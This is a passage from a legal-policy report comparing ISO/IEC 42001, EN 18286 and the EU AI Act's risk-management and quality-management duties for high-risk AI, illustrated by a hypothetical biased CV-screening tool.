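Under Article 9 of the Act, the same finding is a risk to a fundamental right, freedom from discrimination. According to the European Commission's slides, the provider must first eliminate or reduce the risk through design and development, as far as is technically feasible. If retraining on better data is feasible and would halve the gap, the company has to retrain the model rather than just put a warning in the manual. It must then add suitable safeguards for risks it cannot eliminate, such as human review of borderline rejections.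 It must also give employers the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

Article 9 also requires testing before the product goes on sale, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance and appropriate to the intended purpose. The company therefore cannot look at the six-point gap and then choose ten points as its limit. Even if it had chosen ten points beforehand, a public authority could object that this limit is not appropriate for hiring.

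Article 17 then requires written procedures that make these steps routine. If the gap appears only after sale, the post-market monitoring system should detect it, and the company must feed the finding back into its risk management. If the gap breaches EU law protecting fundamental rights, it may also count as a serious incident, which the company must report to the authorities.

### Does the impact assessment require less harm?

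The best reply to the Commission is that ISO/IEC 42001 already protects people outside the organisation. Clause 6.1.4 requires a process for assessing how an AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. Clause 8.4 makes this assessment part of the organisation's operations, and a group of controls in Annex A supports it. Under the definition in clause 3.24, the organisation must address the impacts as well as identify and evaluate them. ISO also offers a complementary standard on such assessments, ISO/IEC 42005.

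This reply rebuts the broadest form of the criticism, Hennessy and Mügge's claim that ISO understands risk as operational risk and not as risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. The claim is too sweeping for ISO/IEC 42001, which requires organizations to consider individuals and societies in both the risk assessment and the impact assessment. In the CV-screening case, a company that recorded only the danger to its own reputation would not be following the standard.

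But the impact assessment does not oblige the provider to reduce the harm to a set level. The word "addresses" in the definition leaves open how far the organisation must go. Clause 6.1.3 lets managers accept the remaining risk, and the clauses on risk treatment do not require a change of design before a warning to users. The related controls do not appear to add either requirement. ISMS.online's *What Is ISO 42001 Annex A Control A.5*, a software vendor's guide, describes the main one as a process that covers triggers, consequences, likelihood, "acceptance decisions" and mitigation. A company could carry out a thorough impact assessment, find the six-point gap, document it and still sell the tool unchanged without breaching these clauses.

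The Act does not set a numerical limit either. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", and the provider makes that judgement first. Legal scholars are still working out what Article 9 demands. For example, *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes "conceptual tests" for deciding when mitigation is appropriate and state of the art. The two regimes therefore differ less than they would if the Act set a fixed limit. But the Act does require the provider to reduce the risk as far as technically feasible and to fix its thresholds before testing, and it allows public authorities to challenge the result. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no equivalent duty to reduce risk, so a provider could meet all its requirements and still fall short of Article 9.

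## What was decided: two European standards with different legal effects

JTC 21's August 2024 dashboard, which ETUC circulated, has two neighbouring entries for Working Group 2. The first is the adoption of ISO/IEC 42001, which was still at the preliminary stage. The committee had approved the proposal to make it an active project, with Belgium voting against. According to a note in the entry, the committee had not yet decided whether adoption was "still needed", and the Commission would not harmonise the text. The second is a new standard on quality management "for regulatory purposes", which the working group was already drafting with Smith as editor.

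The dashboard gives no reason for the Belgian vote. Belgium could have objected to the text or to having two overlapping standards. The doubt about adoption is easier to interpret. The adoption project has a lower item number than the new standard (JT021011 against JT021039), so the committee probably registered it first, perhaps when the text might still have been used to support the Act. After the Commission ruled that out and the second project began, adoption could only give Europe its own edition of a standard that companies could already buy. No public minutes confirm this sequence, which is inferred from the item numbers.

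No JTC 21 vote on offering ISO/IEC 42001 for citation is publicly known. The dashboard records a vote on adopting the standard and, separately, the Commission's position on harmonising it.

According to the ETUC newsletter, which does not claim to give the official position of the bodies it covers, JTC 21's refusal to develop standards jointly with ISO and IEC covered risk management and trustworthiness, but not quality management. The refusal still affected the quality management standard, which relies on the risk management standard for one of its most important elements. By then, Working Group 2 had set up three groups on risk, dealing with terminology, the acceptability of risk and the fit with existing frameworks. The Commission's side had criticised ISO/IEC 42001 over its risk terminology, and the standard gives companies the most discretion in deciding what risk is acceptable.

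### From two projects to two standards

JTC 21 adopted ISO/IEC 42001 despite its doubts. The European version, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, is the unchanged international text and has no link to any EU law.

The other project took longer to draft and had more steps to complete. CEN-CENELEC submitted the draft, prEN 18286, to public enquiry on 30 October 2025, seven weeks after the due date. Smith explains that, besides the national bodies, 17 partner and liaison organisations could comment, including ETUC, ANEC and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. At that stage, the catalogue entry listed a forecast publication date of the end of January 2027.

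The standard came out about six months earlier than that. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry, records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, so the text seems to have gone through the second vote even though the technical boards had allowed drafts for the AI Act to skip it. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication on 30 July and called the standard the first in support of the Act. ANEC's experts had contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

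Digital Policy Alert reports that the Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es.

### What the drafters reused

The public draft of October 2025 can be compared in detail with ISO/IEC 42001, though the committee could still change clauses after the enquiry and did change the scope. The draft covered organisations that provide AI systems in general. The abstract of the final version, in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), adds that the standard is primarily for organisations that place high-risk AI systems on the market or put them into service. Neither version covers companies that only use AI, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 does.

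Annex D matches the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, but it is a poor guide to what the drafters borrowed. It mostly pairs whole clauses, such as "Support" with "Support". Some headings in the ISO/IEC 42001 column use the ISO 9001 term "quality management system", and the table closely resembles the one for ISO 9001 in Annex C. Annex D also lists no counterpart for the clause on operation and control, although that clause's rules on nonconformities (failures to meet a requirement) come largely from ISO/IEC 42001.

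Notes within the clauses are more informative. In them, CEN-CENELEC acknowledges the following reuse:

| Subject | Clause in the draft | Source in ISO/IEC 42001 | Extent of reuse | Listed in the draft's Annex ZA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties of top management | 5.1 | 5.1 | Modified | Yes |
| Policy | 5.2 | 5.2 | Modified | No |
| Objectives | 6.2 | 6.2 | Modified | No |
| Correcting nonconformities | 9.6.1 | 10.2 | Modified | No |
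| Records of nonconformities | 9.6.2 | 10.2 | Identical | No |
| Reporting of concerns by staff | 10.2.1.3 | B.3.3 | Modified | No |

The last column matters because only the clauses in Annex ZA give a presumption of conformity. Of the passages that the notes trace to ISO/IEC 42001, only the duties of top management are on that list. The others still have an effect, since clause 5.1 itself requires managers to establish the policy and the objectives. But the borrowed material is mostly general management practice, and the drafters wrote other clauses to cover the specific points of Article 17. This fits the JRC's view that ISO/IEC 42001 had relevant clauses but was not sufficient on its own.

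The two texts also resemble each other because both draw on the common template that ISO uses for all its management system standards. Many of the draft's definitions, including those of audit, competence and corrective action, come from that template. The draft takes other material from ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terminology, including its definition of training and the model for its diagram of the AI life cycle. The home-grown draft therefore takes more from international standards than just the six borrowed passages.

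The draft of EN 18286 does not require everything that ISO/IEC 42001 does. Clause 9.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to run internal audits, whereas the draft mentions them only as one source of information for management reviews. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 includes a process for staff to report concerns, and an organisation must either apply this control or justify leaving it out, but the draft makes it optional. A provider that follows EN 18286 would therefore not automatically qualify for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

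### What quality and risk mean in EN 18286

ISO 9000, the international vocabulary for quality management, defines quality as the degree to which an object's characteristics fulfil requirements, which can include customers' expectations. EN 18286 removes "degree" and inserts "regulatory", so that quality means having characteristics that fulfil regulatory requirements. A note adds that quality here concerns compliance with the AI Act.

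This changes the borrowed clauses even where their wording stays close to the original. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company might set an objective of making its software screen CVs faster. Under the draft, a quality objective is a measurable goal for meeting regulatory requirements consistently throughout the life cycle, so faster screening would count only if it served compliance. The notes to clauses 5.2 and 6.2 give this regulatory purpose as the reason for the modifications.

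The draft defines risk as the Act does, as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights and can be immaterial. When a risk concerns those rights, severity depends partly on how many people it affects, whether anyone can remedy the harm, and whether those affected are under 18 or otherwise disproportionately exposed.

EN 18286 redefines risk but keeps the organisation-centred idea of it in a supporting role. Clause 6.1 deals with risks to the functioning of the quality management system, such as a shortage of expertise. Such a shortage may lead to harm, but it is not itself a combination of the probability and severity of harm. The clause closely follows the structure of the common ISO template, though without the "opportunities" that ISO/IEC 42001 pairs with risks. In a note, the drafters warn readers not to confuse the work under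 clause 6.1 with risk management for the AI system under clause 8.1.

### What the drafters added

The main addition is the strategy for regulatory compliance in clause 4.4. The provider has to show how it meets each of the Act's essential requirements, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It can use cited harmonised standards, common specifications adopted by the Commission, other standards, or its own solutions. If it relies on other standards or its own solutions, it must justify its measures and provide objective evidence that they meet the requirement.

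The provider can therefore choose its method but, unlike with the controls in ISO/IEC 42001, cannot leave out an applicable requirement.

Clause 8.3 then requires the provider to translate the law into specifications for each AI system, which must be complete, unambiguous and possible to verify or validate. Under clause 8.4, test plans need "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable" measures for deciding whether a result is acceptable. For the CV-screening tool, the company would have to document the largest difference between ethnic groups it accepts and how it measures that difference. The draft leaves this limit to the company, but an auditor could check the result against it, and an authority could ask why it was appropriate.

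Post-market monitoring under clause 9.4 runs from the day a system goes on sale until nobody uses it. The provider must collect information from sources such as deployers, logs and complaints, and track whether its measures against risk work. If the provider cannot detect problems without the deployer, the instructions for use must include any monitoring requirements needed to mitigate risk. For example, an employer using the CV tool might have to report rejection rates to the vendor.

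Clause 9.5 requires providers to report serious incidents within two days if they involve critical infrastructure, ten days if they involve a death and 15 days in other cases. Providers may send an incomplete report and complete it later. Article 73 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also applies the two-day limit to "widespread infringements", which the draft's list omits. Unless the final text corrected this, a provider that copied the list into its procedures could miss a statutory deadline.

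Consultation on fundamental rights is a weaker addition. Annex A describes a process in which the provider identifies the people its system could harm, especially disadvantaged groups, consults them or their representatives, and informs them of the outcome. It recommends starting before design begins, but the annex is informative, and the clauses that refer to it state only that the provider "should consider" consultation. An example describes consulting workers as essential when a provider develops a recruitment tool, but examples do not create requirements. The vendor of the CV tool could therefore follow every mandatory clause without consulting job applicants.

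### The limits in Annex ZA

The draft's Annex ZA matches clauses to all thirteen points of Article 17(1), the coverage the Commission had requested. The most important qualification is that Clause 8.1 covers point (g), the risk management system, only if the provider uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9.

Clause 8.1 requires a risk management system aimed at a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and adds that the provider can use prEN 18228, the companion standard on risk management. It does not explain how far the provider must reduce a risk. The main objection to ISO/IEC 42001 was that it contains no duty to reduce harm. This objection is therefore addressed by Article 9 and prEN 18228, the standard written for it, and EN 18286 only refers the provider to them. According to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), prEN 18228 was still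 a draft in May 2026. Without a cited standard for Article 9, a provider must prove by other means that its risk management complies, even if it follows EN 18286 in full.

The annex has other limits:

- **Technical documentation.** It covers only the first sentence of Article 11(1), under which the provider must draw up the documentation before sale and keep it up to date. The detailed list of contents in Annex IV of the Act falls outside it.
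- **Size of the provider.** It marks Article 17(2), which lets providers scale the system to their size, as "Not covered". A small firm that simplifies its procedures gets no presumption that it has simplified them correctly.
- **Serious incidents.** It covers the duty in Article 17 to have a reporting procedure, but does not list Article 73, which contains the reporting duty itself.
- **Duration.** The presumption lasts only as long as the Official Journal keeps the reference on its list.

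These are the limits in the enquiry draft, and the published annex may differ.

### The gap between Article 40 and Article 17

Even a complete Annex ZA could not settle whether the law allows a presumption of conformity for quality management, because Article 40(1) refers to Section 2 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 17, which covers quality management, is in Section 3. The most likely explanation is the usual design of EU product laws, which set essential requirements for a product. Products made to harmonised standards are presumed to meet those requirements. In the AI Act, the requirements are in Section 2, while Section 3 sets out what companies must do, including running a quality management system.

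The presumption of conformity can cover quality management systems, as it expressly does under Article 8 of the 2017 Medical Devices Regulation. Article 40(1) of the AI Act also extends it to obligations in a different chapter, those on providers of general-purpose AI models. The legislators could have added Section 3 in the same sentence. It is unclear whether they left it out deliberately or by oversight.

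The draft standard has the same problem. CEN-CENELEC defines the Act's essential requirements as those in Section 2, yet Annex ZA lists Article 17, which is in Section 3, under the heading "Essential Requirements". Read literally, Article 40(1) gives a presumption of conformity for only one entry in that table, the first sentence of Article 11(1), which is in Section 2. The table also lists Article 72 on post-market monitoring, which is in neither section but in Chapter IX.

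The 2026 amendment to Article 40(2) gives some support to the view that standards can cover Section 3, but it does not settle the question, because it mentions Section 3 only for standards that serve both the AI Act and a sectoral product law. A provider could argue that the legislators must have thought standards could cover Section 3, since it would be odd to allow this for AI in machinery but not for a hiring tool. An opponent could reply that the legislators reopened Article 40, named Section 3 in one paragraph and left it out of the general rule.

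The provider has the better argument in practice. The Commission requested a standard to cover Article 17 and then cited it, so an authority that denied the standard any effect would have to explain what the citation was for. A court could still prefer the literal wording. The provider would then lose the shift in the burden of proof, but its documents would remain good evidence of how it complies.

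### What a certificate holder must still do

The company that sells the CV-screening tool is the provider of a high-risk system, so it must comply with Article 17 even if it already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and whether or not it chooses to follow EN 18286. An employer that only uses the tool does not have this duty, although the Act gives deployers other duties.

The company should first check what its certificate covers. If it covers only cloud operations, for example, the company has to extend its procedures to the team that develops the tool. It can keep much of what it has, including document control, training records, management responsibilities and the procedure for correcting nonconformities. Its policy and objectives need new content because they now have to support compliance with the Act.

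The company's larger task is to build what ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify. It needs specifications and test limits for the tool, a post-market monitoring system, a procedure for reporting serious incidents on time, and a compliance strategy that covers every essential requirement. It must also compile technical documentation containing everything the Act lists. If it uses its own methods instead of EN 18286, it must document how they ensure compliance.

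The company's risk assessment needs the most work. The company may have accepted the six-point gap in wrongful rejections under its own criteria, but it now has to apply the stricter test of Article 9. It cannot use its certificate to justify leaving the tool unchanged.

The company can then check its quality management system itself, and has until December 2027 to put all this in place. If it also wants to keep its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it must continue the internal audits and other parts of that standard that EN 18286 does not require.
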